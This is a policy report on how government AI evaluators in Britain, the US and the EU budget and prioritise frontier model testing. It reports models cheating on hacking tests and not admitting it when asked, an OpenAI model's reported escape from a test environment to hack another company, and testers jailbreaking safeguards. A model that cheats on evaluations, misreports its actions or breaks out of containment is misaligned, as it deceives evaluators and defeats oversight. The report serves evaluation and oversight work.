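# How underfunded government AI evaluators should triage frontier model testing

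## Government AI evaluators, their budgets and their tasks

A government AI evaluator is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and for weak safeguards against such misuse. It mainly tests frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. Britain opened the first evaluator in November 2023, and the United States and the European Union now have their own. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore.

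These bodies are small compared with the industry they test. Three months after its launch, the British AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it did not have the capacity to evaluate every released model. Such an evaluator has to triage, deciding which models and risks to test, in what order and at what depth. Its government has to decide how the evaluator should use its fixed capacity, and whether AI companies should pay to expand it, although this might give them influence over the people who test their products.

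### The British, American and European bodies

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The New York Times that even they found the pace of development surprising. He announced the institute that November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and in February 2025 it changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI).

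The American body dates from a 2023 executive order. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and since 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A bill now before Congress would give it a fourth name. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, which works on research and standards, not enforcement.

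The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against companies that supply general-purpose models. Testing models is one of several enforcement tools it can use.

### Kinds of test

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) described its main kinds of test in February 2024. The cheapest is the automated question set, in which a program puts a fixed list of questions to a model and scores the answers. In one early exercise, AISI ran 101 microbiology questions on models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. AISI called such sets "broad but shallow" and used them as screens, to decide where to look harder. Most of the other kinds are deep tests, which need expert time, long computer runs or human volunteers.

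In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time trying to get a model to give dangerous help. A biologist may notice problems that an automatic marking scheme can easily miss, such as a plausible protocol that would fail in the lab, or a vague answer that contains the one detail a novice would lack.

Agent tasks give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a goal to pursue over many steps. AISI showed an early example from METR, an AI safety research lab, at the 2023 Bletchley summit. METR's researchers told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details and gave it no further help. The agent made a plan, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. By May 2026, AISI had reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually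 need 20 hours.

Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. The difference between the groups is the closest any test comes to showing governments what they want to know, which is whether the model makes a bad actor more capable than they would otherwise be. In 2023, AISI and the security firm Trail of Bits had cyber experts judge how well models did on the separate stages of an attack. Because nobody in that exercise worked without a model, it could suggest that novices might gain on a few tasks but could not measure how much.

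Safeguard tests measure how well a developer's defences around a model, its refusals and filters, withstand testers acting as attackers. In AISI's 2023 work, basic prompting got past some models' safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In a 2026 session observed by The New York Times, a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax until the testers' algorithm had sent it thousands of automated prompts. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Safeguard tests can't replace capability tests, or vice versa, because a model that knows a great deal may refuse reliably and one that knows very little may refuse nothing. An evaluator that runs only one of the two can overestimate or underestimate the danger.

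### Evaluators and regulators

Unlike a regulator with approval powers, such as a drug agency, AISI has no power to keep a product off the market until the evidence satisfies it. In 2024 it described itself as "not a regulator" but a secondary check, and said it was not responsible for companies' release decisions and did not aim to designate any system as safe. When its testers find a flaw, they tell the developer, who tries to fix it and reports back.

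Government testing of frontier models can work reasonably well. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AISI. The documents list none found by CAISI, the American center, although it also tests models and has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

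The American case also shows a clear separation between testing a model and deciding what happens to it. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the technology days before, but Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which senior officials and business leaders fought over among themselves. The US government can therefore stop a model, at least sometimes, but its evaluator has no power to do so, and neither officials nor companies are legally required to take its findings into account.

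The EU AI Office can test general-purpose AI models and penalise their providers. The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026, after a one-year grace period. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The fines run up to 3% of global turnover or €15m, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office has started gently, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests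 for information*.

### Voluntary and compulsory access

Evaluators in Britain and the United States can test unreleased models because companies agree to give them access. The US agreements began in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI and continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In May 2026 the US center, CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which is valuable because testers can't tell whether a model that refuses a question could have answered it.

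A company can presumably stop cooperating at any time. The pending American bill, H.R. 9363, would write the center into law without changing this. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the collaboration the bill supports as voluntary.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on goodwill for access, and it has received a good deal. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and held it back from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. Both could be true if developers share their safety methods but not their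 training methods.

Only the EU has a legal right of access to models. Stan describes a power to evaluate them before release, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, notes that the Act generally exempts testing before release. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and the exemption made it unclear whether the Act could be enforced. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Evaluators without legal powers may therefore see a dangerous model before the EU does.

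### Money and staff

AISI has a much larger budget than the other national institute. It reports £66m in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5bn. Its total government backing is £360m. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is good pay for the civil service but poor for the field, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

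For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress directed "no less than" $55m to NIST's AI work as a whole but only "up to" $10m to the center, according to the wording reproduced in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. The center also has a temporary $10m loan from the US government's Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years, which brought its funds for the year to about $15m.

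This loan probably explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer says AISI has almost six times the American funding. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £66m is about $88m, which is nearly nine times $10m and nearly six times $15m. Transformer also says AISI has more than three times the staff, which would mean the American center has a few dozen people.

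For fiscal 2027, NIST requested $27m for the center, up from a base of $11m. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28m. The request includes 34 new positions, two of them for senior specialists in offensive cyber work. NIST would have to find the money in a shrinking budget, since the same request cuts its laboratory funding from $843.9m to $729.2m, and a House draft cuts it slightly further.

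None of this has become law. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026 without full-year appropriations, and a stopgap funds agencies until 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress will most likely pass another stopgap, which could last into February or March. Stopgaps hold spending at existing levels, so the center will enter 2027 with roughly its old $10m unless Congress makes an exception.

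H.R. 9363 would authorise $20m a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20m "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100m, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) counted 36 people in the Brussels unit responsible for evaluating models just before its powers took effect. By late September, the Office's AI safety unit had about 40.

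### Tasks against means

These small teams have many tasks. NIST wants the American center to test domestic and foreign models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse leading Chinese models, and track AI progress around the world. The center also manages the agreements with companies and is supposed to coordinate other federal agencies. AISI also studies whether models can evade human control and how they influence people's views, and it hands out more than £15m in grants. The EU unit belongs to an office that must also deal with complaints from the public and from firms that build on other companies' models, as well as reports from whistleblowers.

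Output is hard to judge from outside. The American center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that companies had not released. But evaluations have no standard size, so the total could include both quick question sets and weeks of expert work. NIST set a modest target of eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money, or four without it. It set that target before June, when the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. In the spring and early summer of 2026, three models from two developers (Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6) each led to a government decision about release or access.

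Suppose the five companies with American agreements each release three frontier models a year, and each model needs checking in five areas: cyber, chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, influence on people, and safeguards. That makes 75 combinations of model and area. A staff of 30 who did nothing else could spend just under five person-months on each, and AISI's 100 technical staff could spend about sixteen if they dropped all their research. Either amount is generous for an automated question set but may be too little for a study with human volunteers. This rough estimate leaves out Chinese models and any retest after a developer changes its safeguards.

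Even the center's supporters in Congress cannot say how much money would close the gap. When Obernolte withdrew the $100m amendment, the stated reason was that nobody could yet know exactly what the center needs to do its job.

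## What an evaluation costs in staff, computing and access

An evaluator can build a question set or a simulated company network once and use it for many models, but must arrange access, run the tests and interpret the results again for each release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, the cheapest kind of test. The draft describes three stages, according to Executive Gov: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A deep test takes more work, which the table divides into seven steps.

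| Step | What it mainly uses | When the cost recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Negotiation, secure systems, monitoring | Every model |
| Building tasks | Engineers and subject experts, often for months | When models outgrow the tasks |
| Elicitation | Engineers and trial runs | Every model, though tools carry over |
| Running the tests | Computing | Every model |
| Reading transcripts | Analysts, with help from software | Every model |
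| Expert judgement | Specialists in hacking, biology and so on | Every model |
| Reporting | Testers and senior staff | Every model |

### Access, tasks and elicitation

An evaluation starts when a developer gives the testers a model or a connection to one. AISI needs secure systems and people to monitor them because it tests models with their filters off, and sometimes with open internet access.

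The testing itself can be quick. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). It ran the model 12 times on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. A typical run took over 15 hours. Twelve consecutive runs would have taken nearly eight days, so AISI presumably ran several at once.

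Building the range, named Zero Energy, took far longer. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI needed a harder range because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed AISI's previous attack simulation, The Last Ones, in April (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, expected Zero Energy to stay unsolved "for a lot longer" than it did. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, both solved it the first time AISI tried them. Testers can still use a solved range to check weaker models, or to compare strong ones by speed and cost, but it no longer shows the limits of the strongest models' abilities.

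The next task is elicitation, in which testers write instructions, choose tools and adjust the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and tracks its work. For long runs in early 2026, AISI added a tool that condenses a run's history so that the model can keep track of more of what it has done. An evaluator can reuse this kind of tool, but the best settings may change from model to model. Testers also find it hard to tell how much of a good score comes from their own engineering. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* acknowledges that the institute could not precisely separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

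### How much computing a test needs

A model can solve more of a task if it works for longer, so test results depend on test-time compute, the computing a model uses during the test. Evaluators usually cap this at a fixed number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In 2026 AISI published two studies of the capabilities that tests miss because of these caps.

In March, AISI and the security company Irregular worked together, each running some of its private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. These limits were much higher than usual, and the newer models made better use of them. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the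 success rate. If that pattern continued, repeating the gain from raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would take another twentyfold increase, to a billion tokens per attempt.

The second study, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, came out in July and covered software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health as well as hacking. Raising the token budget from one million to ten million improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the gain was about 22% with budgets of up to five million tokens.

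AISI then compared the tokens each task needed with the time a skilled person would take. It used 78 of its own hacking tasks, attempted by 11 frontier models released from April 2025 to April 2026, and 211 software tasks from METR, attempted by 20 models released from March 2023 to December 2025. For each task, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human time, following a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes sixty times as long needs sixty times the tokens. AISI gives as illustrations thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These seem to rise faster than the exponent allows, so they are probably loose orders of magnitude.

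A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, which takes a human expert 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A low cap also reduces AISI's estimates of time horizon, meaning the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a government that relied on tests with small token budgets would underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

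Extra computing did not help on HealthBench, a set of health questions, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent trying to break into a server can run an attack, see it fail and try another, but a model answering a health question gets little feedback. Evaluators can probably save money by using small computing budgets for biology and chemistry questions too, although AISI's result covers only health.

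### Why a cheap test gives only a lower bound

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. If the testers let the unfinished attempts continue to 50 million, the score can't fall, because the earlier successes still count and some of the other attempts may succeed. Apart from chance variation between runs, the score at the lower limit is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do with more computing. The same reasoning applies to elicitation, because someone with better tools than the testers may get more out of the model.

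A cheap test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a danger threshold. This matters when evaluators divide a budget between screens and deep tests.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" to make negative results more useful. Testers would raise the budget until the model stops reaching harder tasks, so that a low score reflects the model's limits rather than the budget's. To confirm that performance has plateaued, they have to pay for runs beyond that point. For hacking, the plateau may come only at a very high budget, since the latest models were still improving at over 100 million tokens. AISI hopes to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It has also released optstop,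 a tool that, according to AISI, stops testing where estimates are already precise or stable and continues where they are uncertain.

Irregular has proposed another way to set the budget, based on cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success is high when the token cap is so low that almost every attempt fails. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The cap with the lowest cost per success is a sensible budget for estimating what an attacker would pay. It seems less suitable for ruling out an ability, because a well-funded government might keep paying long after the attack stopped being good value.

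An evaluator also can't save much by skipping tasks that an older model solved, because newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Computing is often cheaper than staff

In AISI's March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The total grows because reliable estimates need many tasks and many repeats. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800 at the average price.

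Zero Energy was a much harder test but still cheap to run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. If the average run cost about as much as the median one, the 23 successful runs cost AISI about $7,000 in total.

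The staff cost much more than the runs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at the American center at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, one engineer working on Zero Energy for five months would have cost $146,000, about twenty times as much as the runs. AISI pays less, but the range surely took more than one person.

Computing can still be the larger cost on some tests. Research & Development World reported that GPT-6 Astra's standard run on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, cost $26,098 in September 2026. According to AISI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens in a software test from the research group Epoch AI. A single attempt using a billion tokens would cost about $2,300 at the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

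### Reading transcripts and catching cheats

Every agent run leaves a transcript, a record of what the model wrote and did. Analysts need to read the transcripts of failed runs because a broken tool or a flawed question can look just like a lack of ability. IFP says evaluators have to search through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning.

Testers also need to check the successes, because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat, meaning that the model did something outside the scope of the task. A model might, for instance, find the answer in a file the testers had left exposed and so appear to have carried out a difficult attack. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their written reasoning often contained no sign of it.

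The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, so an evaluator can't simply reserve checks for cheating for the strongest models. Cheating also undermines the argument that a cheap test gives a lower bound on a model's ability, because false successes can inflate the score until someone removes them.

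Checking the runs can easily cost more than the runs do. If an analyst needs half an hour per transcript, checking 475 runs would take about 240 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, and cost about $40,000 at IFP's rate. The runs would cost less than $5,000 at AISI's average of $10 per run. The analyst could save time by skipping failed runs, in which cheating did not raise the score. AISI has also released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that can help analyse transcripts. But because the models' own accounts are unreliable, someone still has to compare what each model did with what the task allowed.

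Testers can also make mistakes. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zorz notes that the test was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation. But the models might have done better with a human helper or a bigger budget. The evaluator needs security experts to judge how much all of this matters for real companies before it can report anything useful to ministers.

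### Human uplift trials

A cyber range has a clear end point. In Zero Energy, the model had to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password, which a program can check. Laboratory skills are harder to test because the danger depends on what a person can do with the model's advice. Human uplift trials measure this directly, but they need volunteers and a lot of time.

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week, in-person trial. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model a way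 of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether people completed the core tasks.

If each participant spent ten hours a week in the laboratory at $25 an hour, paying all of them would cost about $306,000. The organisers would also need laboratory space, materials and supervisors.

Making such a trial more precise is expensive too. Suppose each group has about 76 people and about 20% of all participants succeed. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 18 percentage points or more, so it could find "no significant difference" even if there were a moderate effect. Detecting a difference of about 9 points would take four times as many people.

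Hong and colleagues' trial was fairly large for its kind, with 153 participants. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields, and found a median of 110 participants per study. Twelve of the research teams included subject experts and eight included social scientists. The interviewees' main difficulty was that AI changes faster than a trial can run. A developer may update the model or its filters halfway through, people in the comparison group may use AI anyway, and participants get better at using it over time. Freezing a version of the model solves the first problem, but the results may then describe a model that few people still use. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026, when newer ones were available.

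Methods for these trials are still unsettled. On 24 November 2026 the American center released a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. (SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term.) An accepted method would save each research team from designing its own, but every trial would still need new volunteers. An evaluator with a small budget can't run a trial for every model, and should probably keep trials for models in which cheaper tests have already found worrying knowledge.

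### What a whole center would cost

In 2026 IFP estimated that the American center would need $26m a year to run basic tests of American and foreign models for the most serious risks, and $84m to do all the work on AI readiness assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan. The larger budget includes $24.6m for developing tests and standards, $13.7m for running tests and monitoring progress in AI, $10.2m for outreach and international standards, and $3.5m for bringing experts into government. The rest covers support staff, overhead, contracts and computing.

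IFP's model assumes a salary of $195,200 for every employee. Benefits and other internal costs raise that to about $350,000. IFP adds 10% for overhead, then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing. The result is about $454,000 per employee, which implies roughly 57 staff for the limited center and 185 for the equipped one.

The extra money in NIST's 2027 request works out at about $470,000 for each new position, which looks reasonable. But IFP acknowledges that assuming a single salary for all staff overstates the pay of administrators and understates the pay of senior technical staff. Because the center competes with AI companies on pay, it could have enough money per employee on average and still fail to hire the few people it most needs.

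The assumption about computing is weaker. Eight percent comes to about $1.8m for the limited center and $5.7m for the equipped one. Either amount is plenty for tests like AISI's in March. Running fifteen models a year on 78 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, would cost only about $117,000. But five attempts at 100 tasks that needed a billion tokens per attempt would cost about $1.15m per model at Zero Energy prices. For fifteen models, that is $17m, three times the equipped center's computing budget. Prices may fall, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for less than half of what GPT-6 Astra needed. Still, the cost depends on the number and length of the runs, so a fixed share of the staff budget predicts it poorly.

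IFP also expects that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so it plans to concentrate engineering work in the early years and later move the engineers to other jobs, such as running the tests. AISI's experience with Zero Energy suggests that hacking tests, at least, need major updates sooner. Some tests will last longer, especially those for weaker models or for abilities that improve slowly. But a center that keeps having to build harder tests can't move many engineers to other jobs, so it would have to hire other people to run the tests or test fewer models.

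Human trials could strain the limited center even more. It would have about $2.2m a year for contracts and grants, and that money would have to cover any trial it commissioned from an outside laboratory as well as all its other specialist help.

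## Choosing which models to test

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which could not test every release, published its rule for choosing models in February 2024, when it had about two dozen researchers. It said it would estimate the risk that a model had harmful capabilities, based on inputs such as the computing used to train it and how accessible it was likely to be. The institute called these inputs proxies that it hoped to improve on.

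By October 2024, the institute (AISI) was concentrating on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general abilities, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky models.

AISI still seems to start with the strongest models. In 2026 it reported tests of the closed models Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. People can use closed models only through a service run by the developer or its partners. AISI also tested Chinese open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and modify it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking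 when it was released. AISI has also studied specialised protein models, which it would not have chosen by looking only for the strongest general-purpose models. AISI publishes only some of its results, so this record is incomplete.

An evaluator can add other filters to AISI's two proxies, and each filter misses different models.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. This makes compute an attractive filter for a small evaluator, which needs only one number per model and can ask for it before training finishes, so that it can book staff in advance.

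The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations, from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no research had shown models above this threshold to be especially dangerous. Most of the bill's supporters saw the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. But OpenAI's next frontier model, o1, improved through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and extra test-time compute rather than a much bigger training run. A far smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

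Anthropic has since provided stronger evidence against the filter. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov noted that the statement covers "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

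An evaluator with a strict 10^26 threshold would therefore have skipped most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, though perhaps not the most dangerous ones. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. An evaluator that relied on those estimates might have tested some models that were below the threshold but worth testing.

Lowering the threshold would bring these models back in, along with many unremarkable ones. The threshold would also have to keep falling as training methods improve. If reaching the same ability took a third as much compute each year as the year before, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to about 10^25 within two years.

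Training compute is also harder to count than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Companies could use these ambiguities to stay just under a threshold, and an evaluator would then have to audit them. Compute is useful for predicting when a big model will arrive, but a low figure is a poor reason to leave a model untested.

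### Developer size

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models. A company might be covered if its total annual spending on AI research or on computing passed a threshold. An evaluator could also use this test to list the companies it should watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, so the list would be short and cheap to maintain.

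This filter catches small but capable models such as o1-mini, and it covers models that a company never releases. But it can't rank the models, so the evaluator would still have to choose among all the models those companies make.

A spending threshold can also miss a strong model from a smaller company. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, had revenue of only $105m in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A threshold designed for OpenAI and Google might have excluded Z.ai, although GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

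### Cheap capability scores

An evaluator can also run a short automated test on every plausible model. AISI estimated in 2024 that such tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Because the tests measure ability directly, they can reveal a dangerous model even if it used little compute or came from an unfamiliar company.

The choice of test matters a lot. CAISI's assessment compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that led to international warnings about hacking.

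| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (advanced school mathematics) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software problems) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (CAISI's private software tasks) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (turning software flaws into attacks) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The science and mathematics scores barely separate the two models because both are close to the maximum. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as the other model. The gap is much wider on CAISI's private software tasks than on the public ones, which may have appeared in training data. A useful screen therefore needs hard tasks from the dangerous field itself, including some private ones.

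A single screening test may still be too narrow. AISI has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between different kinds of hacking, so a low score on one kind is weak evidence about the others. A screen will also wrongly clear some models, and its error rate affects how much capacity for deep testing an evaluator should keep in reserve.

### The size of the step

A model much more capable than any the evaluator has examined in depth deserves more attention than one that is about as capable. AISI said in 2024 that it wanted a method for finding models with "concerning capability jumps".

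CAISI's scoring scale shows how this could work. CAISI combines results from many tasks into one number using item response theory, which accounts for differences in task difficulty. Every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A gain of 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a success rate of 30% to about 43%. An evaluator could choose to run a deep test after any gain of 100 points.

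Evaluators using a 100-point threshold for deep testing would have to measure the gain from the last model that had a deep test. Suppose a developer releases four models in a row, each 60 points better than the one before. None gains 100 points over its predecessor, but together they add 240 points and raise the success rate from 30% to about 63%.

Version numbers are a bad guide to how much a model's capabilities have changed. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from later training, according to the company's model description, *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai reported that hacking ability developed faster than it had expected and that scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. An evaluator could have found this increase by comparing scores, but not by waiting for a large new training run.

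The filter costs little once the evaluator has a stable set of tasks to run on every model. But it can miss a model that is no more capable than an older one and is still dangerous because more people can access it or its safeguards are weaker.

### Breadth of access

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3 also has strong hacking abilities, but anyone can download it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. In Irregular's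 tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It still trailed the leading closed models.

How widely a model is available is a good guide to its risk of misuse, since more users generally means more potential attackers, and developers usually disclose this when they announce the model. But AISI was right to test Mythos Preview immediately, even though few people could use it. A restricted model can show what other models will soon be able to do, and it may cause harm through its own actions, whoever is using it.

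### Open weights and the warning time

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, which is a reason to test such models before release, but evaluators have little or no time to do so.

| Model (2026) | First release | Weights public | Date of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
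| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | 8 July (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | Planned by 27 July | 23 July (AISI and CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Two weeks later | 17 September (CAISI) |

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment nearly three weeks after that delay ended. The British and American institutes were quicker with Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few cyber tests.

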